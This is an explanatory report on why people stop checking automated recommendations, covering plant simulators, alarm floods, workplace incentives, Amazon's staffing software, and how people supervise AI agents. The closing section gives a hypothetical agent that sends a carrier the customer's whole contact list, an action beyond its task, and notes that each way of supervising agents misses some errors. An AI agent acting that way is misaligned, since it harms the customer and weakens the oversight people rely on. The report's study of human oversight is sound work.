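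Suppose a chart normally lists each machine's jobs in the order it will do them, with late jobs in red. A scheduler can quickly see that a rush order is behind a week of routine work. If the software instead groups jobs by an internal priority score, no one may be able to spot the same mistake, even though both jobs are on the screen. Explaining how the software calculates the score would give the scheduler more to study and might not help them find the problem any faster.

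Cegarra and Hoc base their conclusions about complacency on the quality of people's revisions. This is weaker evidence about checking than the AutoCAMS logs, because a planner can examine a schedule carefully and still revise it badly. But it fits the results of the AutoCAMS experiments, in which participants could open every relevant reading and still accept the wrong answer.

### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

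A more recent experiment tested an AI adviser. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Their 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, divided into four groups of 23:

- an unranked alarm list and instructions on paper
- alarms ranked by importance and instructions on paper
- ranked alarms and instructions on screen
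- ranked alarms, instructions on screen and an AI decision support system

The AI system detected faults early and displayed their likely consequences, along with a shortened procedure for handling them. Each participant faced three equipment failures. Two affected the pressure in a methanol tank, and the hardest could overheat the reactor and set off many alarms.

The researchers analysed data from 87 participants. In both tank scenarios, people with the AI reacted faster, restored the pressure sooner and performed better overall than people who had the same screen without it. During the alarm flood, people with the AI acknowledged more alarms, but the researchers found no other significant benefit. The share of participants who failed to bring the plant under control did not differ significantly between the two groups in any scenario.

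The researchers made 34 statistical comparisons between these two groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. But the differences in reaction and recovery time in the tank scenarios were much too clear to be chance, so the AI helped people act faster on fairly simple faults.

It is less clear whether the AI also reduced their workload. Participants filled in a workload questionnaire, but the researchers compared the groups using the simulator's logs, which record what people did, not how hard they found it. In one tank scenario, people with the AI opened fewer of the written instructions, which could mean they had less work to do or did less checking. Participants in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment rated their own workload, which fell most for those whose aid carried out the repair.

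In all three scenarios, the plant's equipment failed but the AI's advice was correct, so the results don't measure how often participants notice bad advice. A participant who followed the advice without checking anything else would have scored very well. Tests of decision support that use only correct advice generally have this problem, because careful checking shows up in the results only as a slower response.

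However, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants preferred the on-screen instructions to the AI's recommendations, and that some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Others tried to follow both and became confused when the two seemed to conflict. Comparing the AI's steps with the on-screen instructions is a form of checking, but participants who thought they had found a conflict tended to stop using the AI without establishing which source was right.

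Several people did not immediately notice the AI's suggestions, and some who used them skipped crucial steps. The researchers had added a button for participants to press when they accepted a suggestion, but participants frequently forgot, so a log of those clicks would have understated how often people followed the AI.

### From two hours in a laboratory to years at work

Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their laboratory work allowed only hours for effects that usually develop over months or years on the job. The formaldehyde experiment was even shorter, with an hour of training and an hour of testing. An experienced operator might recognise an absurd diagnosis without opening any readings, and would have far more to lose by accepting it than a participant in an experiment.

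Experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail of an aircraft. An automated aid improved their decisions when it was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that the advice did not fit. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response as well as identifying the icing problem.

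Gawron cites a study of 143 aviation incidents reported between 1986 and 1992, in which crews lost track of their situation mainly because they failed to monitor it. They failed most often because another task distracted them. The reports confirm that professionals have such lapses outside the laboratory, but they can't show how often, since nobody files a report when a lapse has no consequences.

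Errors were also much more frequent in these experiments than most companies would tolerate. The aid in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment was wrong once in 19 diagnoses, and the one in Bahner's failed on 3 of 14 faults. If an ordering system makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 orders, a manager who approves 50 orders a day would see one about every 20 working days. In the laboratory, a failure kept people checking for the rest of a session of at most two hours. If the effect wears off within a week, the manager will have stopped checking long before the next mistake.

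The simulated errors were also unusually easy to confirm. Participants could find readings that contradicted the diagnosis in a few clicks, whereas a manager who doubts an order for 60 cases may find nothing on the screen to prove it should have been 48. The experiments therefore more likely overstate than understate how often people catch errors in routine approvals at work. Operators who know their plant well could be an exception, particularly when an error is large enough to look strange at first sight.

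Each experiment also gave participants very few errors to catch, and usually only one wrong diagnosis. A detection rate of 57% could therefore mean that everyone catches just over half of all errors, or that 57% of people catch every error and the rest catch none. In the first case, a shop with a single manager would stop about half of its bad orders. In the second, it might stop all of them or none, depending on the manager.

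## Why does checking decline when a system is usually right?

A shop manager who approves 50 orders a day and never finds one wrong has a good reason to check less. Checking takes time, and the longer the system goes without an error, the less the manager can expect to gain from it. Some of the decline is therefore sensible, and the rest comes from limits on attention, fading skills and badly designed alarms.

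### What a check is worth

A check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and d is the chance that the check would find the error. L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes three minutes of a manager's time at $40 an hour, so its cost, c, is $2. Suppose also that the manager would find 80% of errors, and each error found saves $500 of stock. Checking then pays only if the error rate, p, is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 500), which is 0.5%, or one order in 200.

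The manager has to estimate the system's error rate from experience. A manager with no initial view might treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n correct orders and no errors, the estimated chance of an error in the next order is then 1/(n + 2). That is 50% before the first order, about 8% after ten, and 0.5% after 198. The manager would therefore stop checking after about 200 orders, or four working days.

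| Situation | Checking pays if p is above | Correct orders before checking stops | Working days at 50 orders a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = $2, d = 0.8, L = $500 | 0.5% | about 200 | 4 |
| Larger loss, L = $50,000 | 0.005% | about 20,000 | 400 |
| Busy manager, c = $10 | 2.5% | about 40 | less than 1 |
| Weaker checker, d = 0.4 | 1% | about 100 | 2 |

L is the loss as it matters to the person deciding whether to check, which may be much smaller than the company's loss.

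Managers don't use this formula in practice, but it gives a benchmark for how much checking is reasonable. It assumes that the manager eventually learns whether each order was right. If the manager knows only that their own checks found nothing, they should keep checking until about 250 orders, because those checks would have missed a fifth of any errors. The formula also counts only a check's benefit to the current order. Checks provide information about future orders too, so a manager who plans ahead should keep checking for longer than the table suggests.

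### The feedback trap

A manager who stops checking no longer sees the errors that would show stopping was a mistake. Suppose the system is wrong 1% of the time, twice the break-even rate for checking. It still has a 13% chance of getting all of its first 200 orders right. A manager who stops checking after such a run loses an average of $4 per order in avoidable errors to save $2 in checking. Over 12,500 orders, roughly a year's worth, the net loss is $25,000.

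If the manager saw that the 199th order was wrong, their estimate would double to about 1%, and it would take roughly another 200 correct orders to bring it back to 0.5%. An error that nobody sees doesn't change the estimate. For the same reason, the estimate can stay low when a system that was excellent for the first 200 orders gets worse afterwards, perhaps because a supplier changed the size of its cases.

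Some errors are obvious without any checking. If the system orders too much milk, everyone can see the milk go sour. But if it orders too little, the shelf is empty by lunchtime, which can look like strong sales. A decline in checking does the most harm with this second kind of error, which is easy to miss.

Railway workers made a similar mistake near Doncaster in 2015. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss involving a team that had walked back from its work site while trains were still running. Nothing happened on that walk, so after lunch the workers assumed they could do it again. But the first walk was very little evidence of safety, because unsafe walks usually end without an accident too.

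In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested how correct diagnoses affect checking, using the 88 students who saw either one or two wrong diagnoses in the spacecraft simulator. They expected each correct diagnosis to raise trust and make people put less effort into checking, and they expected people to check even less if nothing went wrong as a result. The researchers compare this to learned carelessness.

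The results support only part of the theory. Students in the longer sessions who had seen no failure came to trust the aid more over the first 90 minutes. But the share of necessary readings they opened didn't fall significantly over 20 correct diagnoses.

The formula suggests that 20 diagnoses were too few for a fair test. Someone with no initial view would still put the chance of an error at 1 in 22, or 4.5%, and opening a few readings took only seconds. The students had heard that the aid was highly reliable, so their own estimates were probably lower, but many would still have had reason to check. The experiment therefore does not show whether checking declines after 2,000 correct results, which an ordering system can produce in two months.

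### Other work to do

The manager's three minutes cost $2 in wages, but they may cost $10 in lost sales if a queue is forming at the till. In a 2012 conference paper summarised by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones describes operators as making a similar trade, weighing a lower workload against the risk that the automation fails. This fits the 1993 finding that people missed more failures when automation was consistently reliable, but only if they had other tasks to do.

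*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites two studies in which operators did not always defer to the computer. In one, they performed worse with a computer aid than without it, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In the other, people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy, the opposite of what would be expected if busy people simply relied more on the machine. But overriding isn't the same as checking, since a hurried operator can easily reject a recommendation without examining it.

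### Watching for something that rarely happens

Attention fades when a person watches a screen that barely changes. Bainbridge, citing experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so automatic alarms have to do it.

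More recent work supports a milder version of this claim. The University of Chichester reports that in studies of lifeguards, detection fell significantly after 10 to 30 minutes regardless of experience, although experienced lifeguards did better than novices. In his commentary *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), Benjamin Sharpe, who ran the studies, argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for people. He may well be right, but lifeguards with imperfect attention still notice many swimmers in trouble.

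Researchers disagree about why attention fades. Some argue that monotony makes people mindless. Grier (2003) instead attributes missed signals to the strain of prolonged effort, and cites studies in which people became more tired, restless and sleepy during a watch and had more headaches. Sleepiness fits either explanation, but the heavy workload and stress that people report are harder to reconcile with mindlessness. If Grier is right, an operator can miss a fault after an hour of trying hard to spot one.

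The half-hour limit applies less well to someone who approves recommendations one at a time. In the spacecraft simulator, an alarm signaled when to look, and participants kept opening nearly all the necessary readings for two hours. The situation of an operator watching a predictive controller that runs by itself is much more like that of Mackworth's subjects.

When errors are rare, most recommendations that look odd are fine, so a sensible reviewer needs stronger evidence to reject one, even when not tired, and the real errors become harder to catch. Signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's skill from their readiness to object, shows how large this effect can be.

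Take a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, about the same as Reviewer C in the earlier example, and suppose that missing an error costs 50 times as much as rejecting a good recommendation. To minimise the total cost, the reviewer should reject a recommendation when the evidence favours an error by more than this ratio:

(1 − error rate) ÷ (50 × error rate)

| Error rate | Ratio required | Detection rate | Good recommendations rejected | Errors missed per 10,000 recommendations |
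|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.65 | 89% | 22% | about 33 |
| 0.3% | 6.6 | 52% | 3% | about 14 |

The reviewer's detection rate falls from 89% to 52% with no loss of skill or effort. Fewer errors get through in total because the system makes far fewer. The reviewer is still making the best choices given the costs, but a company that looked only at the detection rate would think the reviewer had become careless.

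### Losing the skill to judge

Checking a system is easier for someone who could do its job. Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice that maintains this ability. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a controller do the work, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. If the readings then swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy adjustment.

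Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and that they develop it by acting and seeing the results. Classroom training without practice is a poor substitute. In 1983, many plants still had operators who had learned by running the process manually, and Bainbridge worried that the next generation would lack those skills.

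An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching for alarms lacks this knowledge and has to gain it during an emergency.

A controller can make a fault harder to notice by compensating for it. Suppose a tank has a slow leak and the controller keeps opening the inlet valve to hold the level steady. The level looks normal for hours, until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. The level then starts to fall, and the operator learns about the leak. Checking the level more often would not have revealed the leak earlier, because the evidence was in the valve position.

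In the formula, d is the chance that a check finds an error, and it falls as operators lose skill. If d drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the system must make errors twice as often before checking is worthwhile. Operators who have lost the ability to judge recommendations therefore have less reason to check them, and with less practice their judgment gets worse.

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies, and the short experiments since then give only mixed support for its claim that manual skill fades with disuse. Manzey and colleagues found that only participants whose aid had carried out the repairs for them had problems returning to manual work. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and co-authors found the opposite, with better manual performance after the most automated aid failed completely, apparently because its users had spent more time cross-checking. Neither experiment lasted long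 enough to test the effect of years of disuse, which was Bainbridge's concern.

### Too many alarms

Bainbridge recommended alarms to alert operators to rare faults they might otherwise miss, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them. She also asked who would notice if the alarm system itself stopped working.

Even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose one reading in 1,000 has a fault, and the alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off for 1% of normal readings. In 100,000 readings it will catch 99 faults and give 999 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms are real. Parasuraman and Riley traced many such false alarms to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare faults are.

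Real alarms can also arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reports that the control room received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before a fire at the Ohio refinery on 20 September 2022. Faults had worsened during the day, and naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed into a drum that normally held fuel gas. The release and fire killed two brothers who worked there, Ben and Max Morrissey.

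In the last 75 minutes there were 765 alarms, or one every six seconds. If an operator needed 30 seconds to assess each one, assessing them all would have taken more than six hours of work, enough to occupy five people full-time for those 75 minutes. Industry guidance defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. This flood averaged 102 in ten minutes, and according to British guidance, operators are very likely to stop using the alarm system when the rate exceeds 100.

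The most frequent alarm in that period was for high flow from another unit into the fuel-gas drum. At 6:30 p.m. it went off 22 times in one minute. The operators could have used it to work out where the liquid was coming from, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve feeding naphtha to that unit stayed open until nearly 20 minutes after the fire began.

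Inattention does not explain this well. The plant had been in trouble all day, so the operators had no reason to think everything was fine. The alarm was also less clear than it seems in hindsight. It indicated high flow on a line that normally carried only gas, and the operators had to work out that the flow was now liquid. One operator had temporarily silenced two high-level alarms on a tower that was filling with naphtha. The control system allowed this so that operators could silence alarms they already knew about.

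The investigators concluded that better filtering of repeated alarms would have made the alarm flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha, though it's impossible to be sure they would have. The company also had an earlier warning, since naphtha had flowed back through a bypass line at the same refinery in 2019.

The usual performance measure hid the danger because it averages over long periods. The main industry standard recommends that alarm systems spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, averaged over at least 30 days. In a 30-day month this allows about 7.2 hours of flood, all of which could fall in one disastrous shift. Toledo met the standard's targets in most months of 2022.

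Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, operators faced false information as well as too many alarms. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and that the screens gave no overview of the process. Checking that valve on the screen would have made an operator more confident in a false reading. The investigators also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, so misleading information was not the only cause.

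### Is "complacency" the right word?

Investigators often blame complacency for this kind of failure. British rail investigators reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers going back to 2005 and found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of cases. Aerossurance, which reports the figure, warns that the term may have been a convenient label.

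Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design. They argued that a missed failure does not show that someone checked too little unless the best rate of checking is known. Suppose an operator has several displays, can look at only one at a time, and, given their other tasks, should ideally look at a certain display every ten seconds. If a fault appears there for only five seconds, an operator who follows this plan perfectly will miss it half the time.

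How long a manager should keep checking also depends on the cost of an error. A manager who stops after 200 correct orders has checked roughly enough if an error costs $500, but has stopped about 19,800 orders too early if an error costs $50,000.

Innes-Jones would replace the word with two more specific ideas. Some people don't perceive a risk, while others perceive it and accept it. In the formula, the first group underestimates p, and the second knows p but still thinks the check isn't worth the trouble. The distinction is useful because telling people about a risk will do little for those who already know.

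Researchers can reply to Moray and Inagaki by measuring how much people check instead of inferring it from missed failures. The 1993 experiment on consistently reliable automation measured missed failures, so it doesn't meet Moray and Inagaki's standard by itself. The spacecraft experiments come closer, because the researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis. By that measure, 6 of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues had checked too little, and the other 5 had checked enough.

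The list of necessary readings shows what it takes to verify a diagnosis, but not whether verifying it is worth the effort. Participants were told to check every time, but that doesn't establish whether an operator with a full workload and a very reliable aid should do the same. Bahner and colleagues also counted how often people looked at readings while the aid was silent, but they had no optimal rate to compare this with.

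In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then assigned a penalty to departures from it. In their model, the best plan was the same however reliable the automation was. But under the cost-of-checking formula, a lower chance of error justifies less checking, so the standard for how much to check depends on what the modeller includes.

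When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people using consistently reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than they should have. This supports the claim that such automation leads to poor monitoring. But these people became more efficient as the experiment went on, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Practice with the simulator could have hidden some decline. Even so, Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the improvement did not fit the usual explanation that complacency caused the poor monitoring.

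## How do employers' targets, workloads and enforcement affect checking?

An attentive and skilled manager may still approve orders without checking them, because checking takes up the manager's time and sometimes draws blame, while the employer bears most of the loss from a missed error.

### Who pays for a check

In the earlier example, a three-minute check cost $2 and had an 80% chance of catching a $500 error, so it was worthwhile for the company if more than 0.5% of orders were wrong. If the manager's bonus falls by only 2% of any loss, or $10, and the manager also values three minutes at $2, checking is worthwhile for the manager only if more than 25% of orders are wrong (2 ÷ (0.8 × 10)). A manager with no initial view of the system would stop checking after about two correct orders, instead of the 200 or so implied by the company's threshold.

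Performance targets can widen this gap, because companies measure output but rarely count the errors caught. Suppose 1% of orders are wrong and a manager checks 100 orders. The checks take five hours, which costs the company $200, and save $400 on average. The company gains $200, but it records only the five hours the manager spent approving orders. A colleague who approved them all in ten minutes would look far more productive.

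Logging the reasons for overrides helps auditors, but if a company asks for reasons only when people override, accepting becomes the easier choice. Blame can have the same effect. Suppose a manager thinks an order is 60% likely to be wrong, but would get three times as much blame for a bad override as for accepting a bad recommendation. The expected blame is 1.2 units for overriding (0.4 × 3) and 0.6 for accepting (0.6 × 1), so the manager approves the order despite having read and doubted it. Overriding would be safer only if the manager were more than 75% sure the order was wrong.

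The same split can also produce too many overrides. A manager who hears about every empty shelf but never about waste will probably order too much.

### Who answers for a wrong decision?

Many managers don't know who would take the blame. The OECD surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers by phone in mid-2024 for *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). They worked at firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey asked about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, which includes shift schedulers but also simple time-tracking tools. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of American managers said their firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

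The most common concern among managers whose firms used these tools was accountability: 28% said it was unclear who was responsible when a decision was wrong. Some 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines or audits, so safeguards evidently don't always settle who is responsible.

The survey also has some evidence that software doesn't take decisions away from managers. About 60% said the tools improved their decisions, which the OECD attributes partly to greater autonomy. But its brief doesn't report how many managers are allowed to reject a recommendation, or what happens to them if they do. A manager could have more autonomy because they no longer have to ask a superior about shifts, and still have little freedom to depart from the software's schedule.

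Laboratory experiments have tested whether responsibility affects how well people check. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew that the gauges and map that contradicted it were always accurate.

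Students who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.44 for missed events and higher for wrong instructions. But the students answered the questionnaire after flying, so some may have described the aid as responsible because they knew they had relied on it.

In another experiment, Skitka found no significant difference in errors between pairs and people working alone. The experiment assigned 144 students to 48 pairs and 48 solo crews, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. Each crew faced six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. On average, crews missed 1.85 events and followed 3.25 wrong instructions. If two people failed independently at those rates, a pair would miss only about 0.6 events and follow about 1.8 wrong instructions.

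The co-pilots also had up to 75 multiplication problems to do, and only the pilots pressed the buttons, so a pair had less than twice the checking capacity of one person. In many workplaces, a second approver has other work too. Another possible cause is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort as part of a group. Skitka cites an earlier study in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the crew experiment and concluded that teams and individuals were equally prone to both kinds of error.

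The experiment also varied what crews were told about checking. Crews told that they *could* verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, while those told that they *must* verify them followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction made no significant difference either. Crews taught about the specific errors people make with automation followed significantly fewer wrong instructions (2.59), but they missed just as many unannounced events as the others. A company rule that staff must check every recommendation may therefore affect who is blamed for errors more than how many errors staff catch.

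Evidence is mixed on whether making people accountable, so that they expect to justify their decisions, improves checking. *Automation bias*, a flight-simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever their employer does.

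In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, and reports that accountability reduced errors in both. In those studies a researcher was present as an authority figure, and nobody knew how long the effect would last. In Wilkins's own experiment, half of the 40 participants expected an interview after a simulation game, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups scored differently and shared different amounts of resources with the automated player. But the second group had also learned that their results didn't matter, so the expected interview may not explain the differences.

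Wilkins also cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, who found that accountability generally helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know who their audience will be, but employees usually know who will judge them. If a warehouse manager knows that head office wants fewer overrides, having to explain each decision may simply encourage the manager to accept more recommendations.

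### Amazon's staffing software

In June and July 2026, Business Insider published two reports on staffing software at Amazon. Both drew on internal documents, and the second also drew on Slack messages. The main tool, Full Facility Load Balancing, recalculates a warehouse's staffing needs about every three minutes and recommends moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), Amazon's documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called those numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

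The July report described managers who repeatedly ignored the software or asked engineers to switch off its automatic controls. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of that report, mentions two related systems. DOPLERS calculates staffing plans, and the other system automatically records when support workers check in at their stations.

Managers resisted the software because, they said, it overreacted to short dips in parcel volume, pulled workers away from urgent areas and sometimes stopped managers from reassigning idle staff. Workers also couldn't accept new tasks while the systems synchronised. One manager reported that automatic moves had left parcels circling the building instead of going through the first time, and wanted the system off until someone fixed it. Another asked whether the system took into account that Henry, who was 6 feet 3 inches tall and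 weighed 250 pounds, could catch up on a backlog much faster than Henrietta, who was 67, under 5 feet tall and under 100 pounds.

Other overrides had more to do with managers' own incentives, as some managers wanted to keep extra workers to protect productivity in their areas. Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some warehouses were overstaffed, and that people had edited time records to hide hours or exploited loopholes. If Amazon judges a manager on an area's output, an extra worker helps the manager, but Amazon pays the wages and another area may have too few workers.

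Workload probably matters too, although the accounts of the reports don't measure it. A calculation every three minutes means 200 in a ten-hour shift. If each led to a recommendation that took a minute to assess, the manager would spend a third of the shift on them. Many calculations presumably recommend no move, but a manager who also has to run the floor could easily accept or ignore most of the advice without examining it.

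In one document, Amazon wrote that without constraints enforced by its staffing software, manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best scientific model. It planned to track overrides more closely and limit how far managers could depart from the software's recommendations. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that internal roadmaps made "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026. One measure of success was fewer manual interventions in staffing.

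IT之家 reports that during an early test of enforcement, a warehouse manager asked for it to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, an Amazon product manager replied that enforcement was off for the time being.

Amazon said the report's central premise was incorrect. A spokesperson said the company was testing the technology in a small number of US warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the software only gave them better information. According to Amazon, the Slack channel contained a handful of managers who were there to give feedback on the pilot, and the problems were not widespread or persistent. It said some of the quoted material came from an early planning document that didn't reflect how the system now works, and that it was too soon to draw broad conclusions.

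Amazon is right that complaints from a few pilot managers can't show how often the software fails. None of the accounts gives an override rate or compares the results of overrides with what would have happened without them. Amazon says managers make the final decision, but that statement describes the pilot and doesn't rule out stricter enforcement later. A separate Amazon platform already plans labour for more than 100 North American sort centres. An engineer's biography in AWS's *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* describes its goal as fully autonomous, "hands-off-the-wheel" planning.

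Amazon's target of fewer manual interventions is a poor measure of success, because the company could meet it by improving the software, by persuading managers to stop hoarding staff, or by making managers give up on correcting real mistakes. At Zara, managers followed recommendations more often after getting clearer feedback and remained free to disagree, but even there the increase didn't show whether they were checking.

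### Locking a controller's limits

Process plants have faced a similar choice for much longer, because operators can clamp their controllers. According to Boder, most plants let operators change limits and remove non-critical variables from the controller, while a few lock many of the limits. Operators there can only switch the controller on or off and change the limits essential for running the plant.

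The case for open limits is that good operators can respond to problems the engineers didn't foresee. Boder also argues that this freedom encourages them to think about which limits matter at the moment. The case for locking is that operators can't gradually disable a controller while it still counts as switched on. If they dislike what it does, they have to switch it off, and engineers then have to deal with the cause.

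Locking limits therefore makes disagreement easier to see, but it can also make operators give up more automatic control when they disagree. Suppose a controller adjusts ten settings and an operator distrusts how it runs one pump. If operators can change the limits, the operator can restrict that pump's flow and leave the other nine settings under automatic control. If the plant has locked that limit, the operator may have to switch off all ten. This may be worthwhile if an engineer fixes the problem by the next morning, but probably not if the controller stays off for three months.

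Boder gives no figures on which approach works better, and that probably depends on how quickly engineers respond. A plant with an engineer on site and a history of clamping has good reason to lock some limits, but there is much less reason to lock them if the only control engineer is busy with alarms and maintenance, because operators may then be the only people who can adapt the controller in time.

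An operator can switch off even a locked controller. In Amazon's test, however, managers had to ask a product manager to switch off enforcement, and some wanted warehouse leaders to be able to do this themselves. A product manager can watch one Slack channel during a small pilot, but if Amazon expands the system to dozens of warehouses, as it plans to, a manager may have to wait much longer while parcels circle the building.

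### Is enforcement worth the loss of a checker?

Employers have serious reasons for enforcement. Many overrides cost money, as the car-parts experiment showed for mature products, and a manager who hoards workers isn't providing useful oversight. An area manager also sees only part of the building, so a move that looks foolish at one conveyor may relieve a worse shortage at another.

Amazon also argued that it couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is partly true, because if managers reject every recommendation to move workers, nobody sees what the moves would have achieved. But if the software enforces every recommendation, Amazon can't compare the results with those of the managers' alternatives. Amazon could learn more by blocking a random selection of overrides, as the car-parts retailer did, with an exception for urgent or dangerous situations.

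Enforcement also removes much of a manager's reason to check. If a manager can't change a bad assignment or get anyone else to change it in time, checking it has no immediate value, however little effort it takes. The manager may still report the problem so that engineers can fix it later, but this helps only if someone reads the reports.

How much this matters depends on the error. If the software sends two workers to a quiet conveyor, it can send them back a few minutes later, and letting every manager argue about the move may waste more time than the mistake. But if it gives a small 67-year-old worker a heavy job, the worker could be injured. The harm would fall on the worker first, and Amazon's projected savings in labour hours would not show it. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who used such tools reported inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health.

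Amazon therefore has a reasonable case for enforcing routine moves between similar jobs, especially where managers have been hiding hours, but a much weaker case for preventing floor managers from stopping a move that looks unsafe or is causing congestion in the building. A floor manager may misjudge how many people the next area needs, but may also be the only person who can see that the conveyor has stopped.

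## How closely do people supervise AI agents at work?

An AI agent uses a language model and tools, such as a web browser or a company's booking system, to carry out a task in many steps. An ordering system proposes a quantity, which a manager accepts or changes, but an agent asked to rebook a delayed shipment might read the customer's emails, compare six carriers, cancel the old booking, make a new one and write to the customer. A mistake in an early step can make all the later steps wrong.

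A person can approve each step an AI agent takes, approve a plan before the work starts, or look only at the result. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products and research, lists Google's Gemini CLI, which has a restricted mode that prompts before every action, and Devin, which has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked for approval of each action by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to change this default for most of its subscription plans.

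Each method of supervision misses something. Someone who approves single steps sees "cancel booking 4417" but may not know whether the new booking exists yet. Someone who approves the plan knows the intended order of steps but not whether the agent followed it. Someone who checks the result sees that the shipment is on its way but may never learn that the agent also sent a carrier the customer's whole contact list.

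### Who lets an agent run without asking?

Most data on how people supervise AI agents are about programming. The largest collection is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code users can turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent work through a session without manual approvals. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

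Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. In its view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve actions one at a time, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

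Interruptions may reflect careful monitoring, but they are weak evidence of it. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users' interruptions have the same mix of causes, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. Interruptions could also rise without any rise in attention, because a person who has switched off approvals has no other way to stop the agent midway.

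The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and often leaves little to interrupt, so this figure is less worrying than it sounds. Long turns are harder to supervise, and the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

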